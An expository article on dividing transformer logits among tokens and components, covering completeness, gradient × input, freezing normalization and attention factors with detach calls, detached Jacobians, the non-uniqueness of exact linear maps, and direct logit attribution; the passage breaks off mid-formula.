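# Exact and Approximate Attribution of Transformer Outputs to Tokens and Components

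## How a transformer produces a logit, and what it means to divide that logit

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and scores every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A candidate token's score is called its logit. Attribution methods divide one logit among the tokens of the prompt or among internal parts of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "decomposition-based" for a large family of these methods, in which the resulting numbers add up to the logit.

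People want to divide the logit this way because it might explain why a model gave a particular answer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hoped that taking transformers apart would help explain known safety problems and anticipate new ones. A sum also takes little compute, while testing parts by experiment takes a separate run of the model for each part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. But scores that sum to the logit don't necessarily show what would happen if a part were missing.

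### From tokens to a logit

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, represents the prompt as a sequence of positions, one per token. Each position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions. The model first looks up a learned vector of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Attention layers then alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward blocks). Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update for every position, then adds that update to the position's vector.

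The running total at a position is the residual stream. At the last position, where the model predicts the next token, the final total is

$$x = e + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l},$$

where $e$ is the embedding (with a position vector included, if the model uses one), $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Nothing here is an approximation. Textbook descriptions usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as letting every head add its own output separately.

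Attention is the only place where information crosses between positions. Write $\hat x_j$ for the residual vector at position $j$ after a rescaling described below. A head at position $i$ computes a query $q_i = W_Q \hat x_i$, and for each available position $j$ a key $k_j = W_K \hat x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V \hat x_j$, all with learned matrices. The dot product of query and key says how well two positions match. A softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one:

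$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_k/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

with $d_h$ the width of the head. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then averages the values and passes the average through an output matrix, $a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O v_j$. Queries and keys therefore settle which positions the head draws on, while the value and output matrices settle what it carries over.

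An MLP layer works on each position alone. In the plain version,

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} \hat x),$$

where the activation function $g$ acts on every entry separately. ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are; GELU is a smooth relative. Each entry of $g(W_{\text{in}} \hat x)$ is the activation of one neuron, and the layer's output is a sum over neurons of activation times a fixed vector. Many newer models use a gated version instead, from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

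$$m = W_{\text{out}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}} \hat x) \odot W_{\text{up}} \hat x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With Swish, $g(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, this is SwiGLU, which PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

Modern models rescale the residual vector before each layer and once more before the output. The two common recipes are

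$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{r(z)} \odot \gamma, \qquad r(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. (Implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero.) The divisor, $\sigma(z)$ or $r(z)$, is the normalization scale. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) dropped the subtraction of the mean, hypothesizing that models could do without it, and reported comparable performance with 7% to 64% less running time.

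The last step compares the rescaled vector with a learned unembedding vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. In a model with RMSNorm,

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{u_w \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{r(x)}.$$

A final softmax over the vocabulary converts logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and a component that raises every logit equally is credited with an increase that does not affect the prediction. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are". The algebra is the same, with $u_w - u_v$ in place of $u_w$.

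### Where the sum stops being simple

A function is linear if its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input alone. Dividing the output of a linear function takes no ingenuity: feed in the pieces one at a time and write down what comes out. Matrix multiplications and additions to the residual stream all qualify. Bias vectors, where a model has them, add constants that a decomposition can list as a separate term. Four operations do not qualify:

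- Division by the normalization scale. The scale depends on the whole residual vector, so a change in one component's output changes the divisor for all the others.
- The softmax inside attention. A better match with one position takes weight away from every other position.
- Activation functions. ReLU turns 3 into 3 and −2 into 0, but it turns their sum into 1.
- Products of two quantities that both depend on the input: query times key, attention weight times value, gate times the other branch of a gated MLP.

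Several operations on this list involve products. Normalization multiplies the vector by $1/r(x)$. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The softmax affects the residual stream only through weights that multiply values. To divide a logit, we have to decide how to split credit between the factors of each product. The usual choice is to freeze one factor, holding it at its computed value, and give the other all the credit. Arras and colleagues list attention weights and the standard deviation in normalization layers among the quantities that existing methods freeze.

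### Contributions and effects

A contribution is the signed number or vector that a decomposition assigns to one token or component, where a component can be a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. A decomposition is complete if its contributions, together with any stated bias or baseline term, sum to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines completeness relative to a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. The contributions must sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input $x$ and on the baseline. The paper describes this property as a sanity check on how comprehensive the attribution is. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules that pass the score backward through the network, the corresponding property is called conservation and requires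 the contributions to have the same total at every layer.

Completeness is a statement about arithmetic on one run of the model. A removal effect needs a second run. Delete or replace one part $c$, recompute whatever depends on it, and take the difference,

$$f(x) - f(x \mid c \leftarrow c'),$$

so that a positive number means the part had raised the output. The replacement $c'$ may be zero, an average over other inputs, or the value from another prompt, and the answer depends on that choice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that zeros and random noise can push a model away from the activations it normally produces, which makes the result harder to interpret.

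If every later layer recomputes, the difference is the component's total effect. If the later attention and MLP layers keep their original outputs, only the component's own addition to the residual stream changes, and the difference is its direct effect. Only components at the last position can have a direct effect on the next-token logit, since the output of a component at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

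A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model, $y = x + f(x)$, where $f$ is a later layer. When $x = 5$, the direct effect is 5. If the later layer cancels its input, $f(x) = -x$, then $y$ is 0 with or without $x$, so the total effect is 0. If the later layer is a backup that outputs 0 when $x$ is 5 and outputs 5 when $x$ is missing, then $y$ stays at 5 and the total effect is again 0. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual prompts. Scores read from each layer's direct output correlated poorly with ablation results in all but the late layers.

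### Gradients and patching

The gradient of a logit contains its derivative with respect to each input number, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies each input by its derivative. For a linear function $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the scores are $w_i x_i$. They are complete, and each equals the effect of setting $x_i$ to zero. Nonlinear functions can break both properties. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The function is flat there, so $x$ gets a score of 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers $f$ from 1 to 0.

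Activation patching measures the effect directly. It runs the model on one prompt, swaps a single activation $n$ for its value $n'$ from another prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient:

$$(n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. With $n' = 0$, the formula is gradient × input with the sign reversed, so a method for dividing scores and a method for approximating experiments use the same arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for the estimate to miss important components. A softmax may be flat at the original value and steep elsewhere, or direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a small error in one of them can make a large total effect look negligible.

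### One product, several exact divisions

Suppose $y = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, so $y = 6$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed at 2, then $y = 2x_2$ is linear in $x_2$, and $x_2$ gets all 6. If we hold $x_2$ fixed at 3 instead, $x_1$ gets all 6. We could also split the product equally, giving 3 to each factor. *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement-learning paper, also considers shares in proportion to the factors, which would give 2.4 to $x_1$ and 3.6 to $x_2$.

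| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_1$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze $x_2$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Split equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Split in proportion | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gradient × input, nothing frozen | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Removal effect, factor set to 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Four of these rules are complete, but they agree only on the total, so completeness alone cannot identify one of them as correct. No complete rule can reproduce both removal effects, because the effects add up to 12 and the scores must add up to 6. Setting both factors to zero at once changes $y$ by only 6, so the effect of removing both is not the sum of the separate effects. Removal effects also depend on the replacement value. If it is 1 instead of 0, removing $x_1$ lowers $y$ by 3, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 5.

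The equal split can be justified by averaging over orders. If both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time, the first changes nothing and the second adds all 6. Each factor's credit therefore depends on the order, and averaging over the two orders gives 3 and 3. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) notes the match for two-factor products. The equal split is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but removing either factor lowers $y$ by 6, not 3.

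Inside a transformer, both factors often come from the same source, and gradient × input then fails in a different way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows this with a query and a key. Let $X = 3$, $Q = 4X = 12$ and $K = 5X = 15$, so that $QK = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero changes the product by 180. The derivative with respect to $X$ is $4 \cdot 15 + 5 \cdot 12 = 120$, and multiplying by $X$ gives 360, twice the true change. The doubled total in the table was correct as the sum of two separate removal effects, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing a shared source.

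Attribution methods can also disagree on functions that contain no products. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients (a method that accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input) attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective.

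Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, attributions that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a change in one feature. Linear here means that a feature that does not interact with others gets the score it would get alone. A score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it leaves open how unreliable these attributions are for any particular trained transformer.

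Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested how well component scores predict the effect of removing those components. The model had the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 46,080 components when each neuron and each channel of each attention head counts as one. Oskin scored all of them with the final normalization scale frozen, removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring ones at the position of the prediction, and ran the model again. The logit fell by 42, 50 and 47 percent of the sum of the removed components' scores, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. Some of it may also come from the normalization scale, since removing components shrinks the residual vector and the model then divides by a smaller number, which inflates every logit. On the released GPT-2 model, the ratio of actual to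 predicted change in the raw logit was negative, so Oskin prefers to measure damage by the margin between the predicted token and its strongest competitor.

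## Why treating a factor as constant makes the sum exact

In normalization, attention and gated MLPs, the output is a product in which one factor is a linear function of the input and the other depends on the input in some more complicated way. All three fit one form,

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x,$$

where $A(x)$ is a matrix whose entries may depend on $x$. (With two subscripts, $A_{ij}$ still means an attention weight.) Suppose we want to explain the output at one observed input, $x^*$. We compute $A(x^*)$ once, keep it, and let only the vector next to it vary:

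$$L(z) = A(x^*)\,z.$$

This map is linear, and at $z = x^*$ it returns $f(x^*)$. So if $x^* = p_1 + \dots + p_m$, then

$$f(x^*) = A(x^*)p_1 + \dots + A(x^*)p_m.$$

The pieces can be token embeddings, head outputs or anything else that adds up to $x^*$. The proof uses only the distributive law, so it holds no matter how complicated $A(x)$ is.

Layers chain together without losing this property. A layer with its residual connection computes $x + f(x) = (I + A(x))\,x$, which has the same form. If $A_l^*$ is the matrix of layer $l$ at the input that layer actually received, a stack of $n$ layers outputs

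$$(I + A_n^*)\cdots(I + A_1^*)\,x^*.$$

For attention, $x$ stands for the vectors at all positions stacked end to end, since a head mixes positions. Each kind of layer has its own frozen factor:

| Layer | Frozen factor | Linear map that remains |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $r(x^*)$ | $\gamma \odot z / r(x^*)$ |
| LayerNorm | $\sigma(x^*)$ | $\gamma \odot (z - \mu(z))/\sigma(x^*)$, plus the bias $\beta$ |
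| Attention head | weights $A_{ij}$ | $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V z_j$ |
| ReLU | 1 for a positive entry, 0 for a negative one | keep or drop each entry |
| GELU | $\Phi(x^*)$ | $\Phi(x^*) \odot z$ |
| Gated MLP | $g(W_{\text{gate}}x^*)$ | $W_{\text{out}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}x^*) \odot W_{\text{up}}z\big)$ |

### Freezing in code

Nobody has to build these matrices by hand. Deep-learning libraries have a stop-gradient instruction, `detach()` in PyTorch, which passes a number through unchanged but makes differentiation treat it as a constant. One call per layer is enough:

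```python
def rmsnorm(x, gamma, eps=1e-6):
    r = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return gamma * x / r.detach()

def attention(q, k, v, mask):
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-1, -2) / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    pattern = (scores + mask).softmax(-1)
    return pattern.detach() @ v

def swiglu(x, W_gate, W_up, W_out):
    gate = torch.nn.functional.silu(x @ W_gate)
    return (gate.detach() * (x @ W_up)) @ W_out
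```

These functions change the model's derivatives but leave its output the same. The derivative of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is then that token's row of the frozen linear map. Multiplying this derivative by the embedding gives the token's contribution, so the decomposition takes one forward and one backward pass.

For SwiGLU, the code above detaches the whole gate. Detaching only the sigmoid inside Swish would leave both $W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_{\text{up}}x$ as functions of $x$, and their product is not linear in $x$.

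### Bias vectors

A layer with a bias computes $A(x)x + b$. Two such layers in a row give

$$A_2(A_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = A_2A_1x + A_2b_1 + b_2,$$

so each bias becomes one more piece of the sum, carried to the output by the frozen maps after it. In the detached model, we get a bias's contribution in the same way as a token's, by multiplying it by its gradient. The contributions of the inputs and the biases together equal the output.

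The bias total can vary from prompt to prompt even though the biases are fixed parameters. For example, a bias added just before a GELU is multiplied by $\Phi$, whose value depends on the prompt. Biases that feed only a frozen factor, such as those in queries, keys and gates, get no term of their own, although they helped set the frozen value. A value bias passes through a head unscaled because the attention weights sum to one. Some methods spread the bias terms over the tokens so that token scores alone add up to the logit, but then each token's score includes an amount that its own vector did not produce.

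### What the ordinary gradient adds up to

Without the detach calls, gradient × input generally does not sum to the output, and a theorem of Euler's shows by how much it misses in the simplest cases. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^k$. Differentiating $f(\lambda x) = \lambda^k f(x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

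$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x).$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores. A network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases has degree 1, so its scores sum to the output even when no factor is frozen. But transformers contain parts of other degrees.

Normalization has degree 0. Doubling the input vector also doubles the normalization scale and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient × input scores sum to zero. For RMSNorm with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\gamma = 1$, the scale is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$ and the first output is $3/3.54 \approx 0.849$. Gradient × input scores the first entry 0.543 and the second −0.543. If the scale is treated as constant, the scores are 0.849 and 0, which sum to the output. But the second entry does affect the output, because setting it to zero shrinks the scale and raises the first output to 1.414.

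A transformer applies normalization just before the unembedding. Ordinary gradient × input scores for the components of the final residual stream therefore sum to almost exactly zero, whether the logit is 2 or 20. The sum is only almost zero because implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the effect for LayerNorm. The scores that go in at the output side come out at the input side multiplied by

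$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives.

A product of two linear terms has degree 2, so its scores sum to twice the output. This explains the doubling in the previous section's query–key example, and SwiGLU code would produce the same doubling if it detached only the sigmoid. Treating one of the two terms as constant reduces the degree to 1, so the scores sum to the output.

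Softmax attention has no single degree, but the same scaling argument still works. Consider one query position, with match scores $s_j$, attention weights $A_j$ and output $y = \sum_j A_j x_j$, leaving out the value and output matrices because they are linear. If we scale all inputs by $\lambda$, each score scales by $\lambda^2$, since it is a product of a query and a key. Differentiating at $\lambda = 1$ gives

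$$y + 2\sum_j A_j\,(s_j - \bar s)\,x_j = y + 2\,\text{Cov}(s, x),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score under the attention weights and the covariance uses the same weights. The extra term is large when the positions that match best also hold unusual vectors. Ali and colleagues derived this equation for inputs centred at zero, though the scaling argument does not need that assumption. For a small case, let two positions hold the numbers 1 and 0 and let the query be 1. The scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731. Gradient × input sums to 1.124.

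### Two detach rules for transformers

The detach recipe for transformers comes from Ali and colleagues, who derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The standard LRP rule for a linear layer divides each output's score among the inputs in proportion to what each input added to that output. To use it on attention, they treated the attention weights as the fixed weights of a linear layer:

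$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i A_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} A_{ji'}}\, R(y_j),$$

where $R$ is the score of a number and $j$ is the position that reads. For LayerNorm they treated the division by the standard deviation as a fixed multiplication. They then observed that nobody needs to code either rule, because gradient × input on a model with those two factors detached gives identical scores. A position gets no credit for its query, since the query acts only through the frozen weights. Researchers had already used this strategy on the gates of LSTMs, an older recurrent design.

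Ali and colleagues checked conservation on a BERT model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and on a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, that recognizes handwritten digits cut into patches. With both rules, the scores summed to nearly the model's output on each example. With plain gradient × input they did not, and on the digits the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. They think biases in the linear layers explain the small gaps that remained under their rules. GELU may be another cause in BERT, because neither rule changes how it is handled. For an input of 1, GELU returns 0.841, while gradient × input gives 1.083.

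A second set of tests asked whether the scores rank the inputs well. For text, the researchers replaced every token with a placeholder for unknown words, then restored the original tokens in order of score and tracked the probability of the correct class. For graphs, they added the nodes back to an empty graph. A higher area under this curve means that the top-ranked inputs restored the prediction sooner. The table gives four of the nine datasets:

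| Scores from | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets | Molecule binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm scale frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Freezing both the attention weights and the LayerNorm normalization factor did best on all nine datasets, ahead of several attention-based methods. It also did best when the researchers removed the inputs with the smallest scores first and measured how far the output moved. Most of the gain came from LayerNorm. Freezing only the attention weights made little difference, and on two of the four datasets shown it was slightly worse than freezing nothing. This fits the algebra, since normalization cancels nearly the whole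 total, while attention adds a covariance term that may be small. Freezing both was also faster, taking 0.012 seconds per explanation against 0.017 for plain gradient × input, because there is less to differentiate.

These results are better evidence for freezing than the conservation check is. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the total but not the ranking, so a correct total cannot by itself improve the ranking, and the frozen scores must be better in some other way. However, these tests measure how well a method ranks tokens, and a method can rank tokens well even if its scores are far from the effects of removing those tokens.

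Ali and colleagues also applied the method to a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, to look for bias toward names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed predictions most strongly toward positive sentiment, and names such as "chan" and "castro" most strongly toward negative. Ali and colleagues argue that the method is less prone to confounding than a plain correlation between names and predictions, because it separates each word's contribution from those of the other words. But the separation is incomplete because the frozen factors depend on the whole sentence, so the same name can get a different score when only its neighbours change.

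### A language model as one matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended the recipe to whole modern language models. Golden detaches the variance term in the normalization layers, the softmax output in attention and the nonlinear part of the gated activations. The matrix of derivatives that results is the detached Jacobian. It contains one matrix $J_i^+$ per input token, and together they reproduce the model's final vector $y^*$, from which it computes the logits:

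$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+\, x_i^*.$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing all of them for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds. There is no bias term because the method relies on models whose linear layers have no biases.

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrated the method on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstruction was below $10^{-13}$, which rounding alone can explain. In 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, rounding alone should produce relative errors of roughly $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. When Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the same inputs, the result was far from the model's output, as expected from the degree argument.

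The small error confirms that the detach calls are in the right places and that no bias is missing. It is not a discovery about these models, because the identity guarantees it, and a randomly initialized transformer with the same layers would also pass the test.

### Moving away from the observed input

Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and would be extremely different a short distance away. An earlier version of the work described the maps as locally linear, but the later one calls them "pointwise" linear. This is the better term because the factors treated as constant in a transformer change as soon as the input does. A ReLU network without biases is linear in the stronger, local sense, since its factors of 0 and 1 stay the same for small changes in the input and one matrix therefore applies throughout a region.

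The product rule identifies what freezing leaves out:

$$df = A(x)\,dx + \big(dA(x)\big)\,x.$$

The frozen map keeps the first term and drops the second, so it can incorrectly predict the effect of even an infinitesimal change, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly.

Swish, also known as SiLU, is defined as $y = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 1$, $\text{sigmoid}(1) = 0.731$, so $y = 0.731$. Holding the sigmoid factor at this value gives the frozen map $0.731x$. The ordinary derivative at the same point is 0.928, so the tangent line predicts the output as $0.731 + 0.928(x - 1)$.

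| $x$ | True output | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The frozen map is the straight line from the origin through the observed point. It gives the exact change in output when we remove the whole input, but it predicts the effect of a small step poorly. The tangent is accurate for small steps and wrong at zero. Gradient × input overstates the output because it multiplies the tangent's slope by the full input.

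Attribution usually concerns the effect of removing part of the input, and neither line predicts that reliably. Suppose the input of 1 is the sum of two components' outputs, 3 and −2. The frozen map assigns them contributions of $0.731 \cdot 3 = 2.193$ and $0.731 \cdot (-2) = -1.462$, which sum to the output, 0.731. But if we remove the first component, the input becomes −2 and the output becomes −0.238, so the removal effect is 0.969, less than half of the component's contribution. If we remove the second, the input becomes 3 and the output becomes 2.858, so the effect is −2.127, which is larger in magnitude than the contribution.

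Golden suggests that accuracy near an input matters less for language models, because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points slightly away from them. This is a reasonable reply if we only want to make infinitesimal changes. But replacing one token with another is a large change, and if a map is inaccurate near the input, we have little reason to trust it further away.

In one experiment, Golden did apply the map to an input other than the one it was computed for. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into the model's activations. A Qwen 3 model given "Here is a painting of the" continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture semantic content. The paper presents one example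 for each of three models as pilot results, and the map is not guaranteed to be exact on the new prompt. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Golden finds that the matrices are close to rank one, so they send almost any input toward the same few output directions. Adding a fixed vector in one of those directions might work equally well.

### Many matrices fit one input

Even at the observed input, the linear map is not unique. Let $B$ be any matrix with $Bx^* = 0$. Then

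$$\big(A(x^*) + B\big)\,x^* = f(x^*),$$

so the altered map reproduces the output just as exactly. The contribution of a piece $p_i$ changes by $Bp_i$, and these changes sum to $Bx^* = 0$. The product from the previous section, $y = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, is the smallest example. Freezing $x_1$ gives the row $(0, 2)$ and freezing $x_2$ gives $(3, 0)$. Their difference, $(3, -2)$, multiplied by the input gives $3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 3 = 0$.

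Control engineers have known about this freedom for decades. They write the equations of a nonlinear system, such as a missile or a satellite, as $A(x)x$. At each instant they treat $A(x)$ as constant and apply a method designed for linear systems. Çimen explains in *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control* that such a factorization exists for every continuously differentiable $f$ with $f(0) = 0$. Averaging the Jacobian along the line from zero to $x$ gives one, and this is what integrated gradients does. For a single variable the factor has to be $f(x)/x$. With two or more variables there are always at least two factorizations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $\alpha A_1 + (1-\alpha)A_2$ is also a factorization for every number $\alpha$. In the product example, suppose $A_1$ treats $x_2$ as constant and $A_2$ treats $x_1$ as constant. Then $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the equal split, 3 and 3,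 while $\alpha = 10$ gives scores of 60 and −54, which still sum to 6.

The freedom is in fact total when the pieces are linearly independent. A linear map can take any values we like on independent vectors, so we can pick any contributions that sum to $f(x^*)$ and find a matrix that produces them. The embeddings of different tokens sit in different coordinates of the stacked input, so they are always independent unless one of them is zero. Every complete division of the output among the tokens, however absurd, therefore comes from some exact linear map. For example, the matrix

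$$A' = \frac{f(x^*)\,x^{*\top}}{\lVert x^* \rVert^2}$$

reproduces the output of any function at all. It gives each token credit in proportion to the squared length of its embedding and uses nothing about the network except its final answer. Its reconstruction error would be as small as Golden's.

So "equivalent linear system" can mean only that the two systems give the same output on one input. Claims about the matrix itself need more support. Golden reports that the detached Jacobians are extremely low-rank and concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The measure is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. But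 the matrix $A'$ above has rank one for every model and every prompt. We can also raise the stable rank by adding to a token's matrix a large multiple of the projection onto everything perpendicular to its embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B this pushes the stable rank toward 3,071 and leaves both the output and that token's contribution unchanged. The network does have low rank when its gates, attention weights and scales are frozen, but other linear maps that agree with the model on the same prompt need not have low rank.

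Çimen gives a parallel from control theory. Engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can steer it to any state. Whether the factored system is controllable depends on the choice of $A(x)$, and the answer need not imply anything about the original system.

The reason to prefer the frozen map to $A'$ is that its factors come from the model's own computation, which narrows the choice of factors considerably. An activation function that acts on one number at a time has only one possible factor, its output divided by its input. A product of two branches, however, can be frozen in more than one way. For example, a neuron's gate in some gated MLP might respond to a negation while its other branch carries the sentiment of an adjective. Freezing the gate attributes the neuron's whole output to the adjective. Freezing the other branch along with the gate's sigmoid attributes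 it to the negation instead. Both versions reconstruct the output to within rounding error, so we cannot use reconstruction error to choose between them.

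## Dividing the final logit among components with the normalization scale frozen

A transformer computes its logits by normalizing the final residual vector and multiplying the result by a matrix. The only nonlinear step is the division by the normalization scale, so it is fairly easy to choose which factor to freeze. If we treat that scale as a constant, the logit splits into one score for every component that wrote to the last position. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution (DLA).

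### Scores for layers, heads, neurons and source positions

In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $w$ is $u_w \cdot (\gamma \odot x)/r(x)$. Multiplying $x$ by the gain $\gamma$ and then taking the dot product with $u_w$ gives the same number as multiplying $u_w$ by the gain first. So we can define $\tilde u = \gamma \odot u_w$ and write

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{\tilde u \cdot x}{r(x)}.$$

Next we replace $x$ by the sum of everything that the model added to the residual stream. With $r$ held at its observed value,

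$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{\tilde u \cdot e}{r} + \sum_{l,h} \frac{\tilde u \cdot a^{l,h}}{r} + \sum_l \frac{\tilde u \cdot m^l}{r}.$$

Each term is a component's score. For a difference between two logits, $u_w - u_v$ again replaces $u_w$.

Heads and MLP layers are themselves sums, so their scores divide further:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Attention layer | $\sum_h \tilde u \cdot a^{l,h} / r$ |
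| Attention head | $\tilde u \cdot a^{l,h} / r$ |
| Source position $j$ of a head | $A_{ij}\,(\tilde u \cdot W_O v_j) / r$ |
| MLP layer | $\tilde u \cdot m^l / r$ |
| Neuron with activation $n_k$ and output vector $w_k$ | $n_k\,(\tilde u \cdot w_k) / r$ |

A layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores plus that of any output bias, which is listed separately. In a gated MLP, $n_k$ is the product of the gate and the other branch. Since $\tilde u \cdot w_k$ depends only on the weights, we can compute in advance which tokens a neuron promotes. The prompt determines the neuron's activation and the normalization scale.

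For a source position, the score combines how much the head reads from that position with what it then writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares two heads that read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". One head has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is perpendicular to the answer's unembedding vector, so it contributes almost nothing to the answer's logit. The other has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

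A source position is not quite the same as a source token. By the time a head in layer 20 reads position 5, the vector there also contains information that earlier attention layers copied from positions 1 to 4. DLA attributes the effect of that information to position 5 as well.

### What folding removes

Moving the gain from the normalization into the unembedding is an example of folding, which rewrites a model's weights without changing its outputs. LayerNorm has two more parts to fold. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, multiplication by the matrix $P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The bias $\beta$ adds the same amount to a token's logit on every prompt. With $\tilde u = P(\gamma \odot u_w)$,

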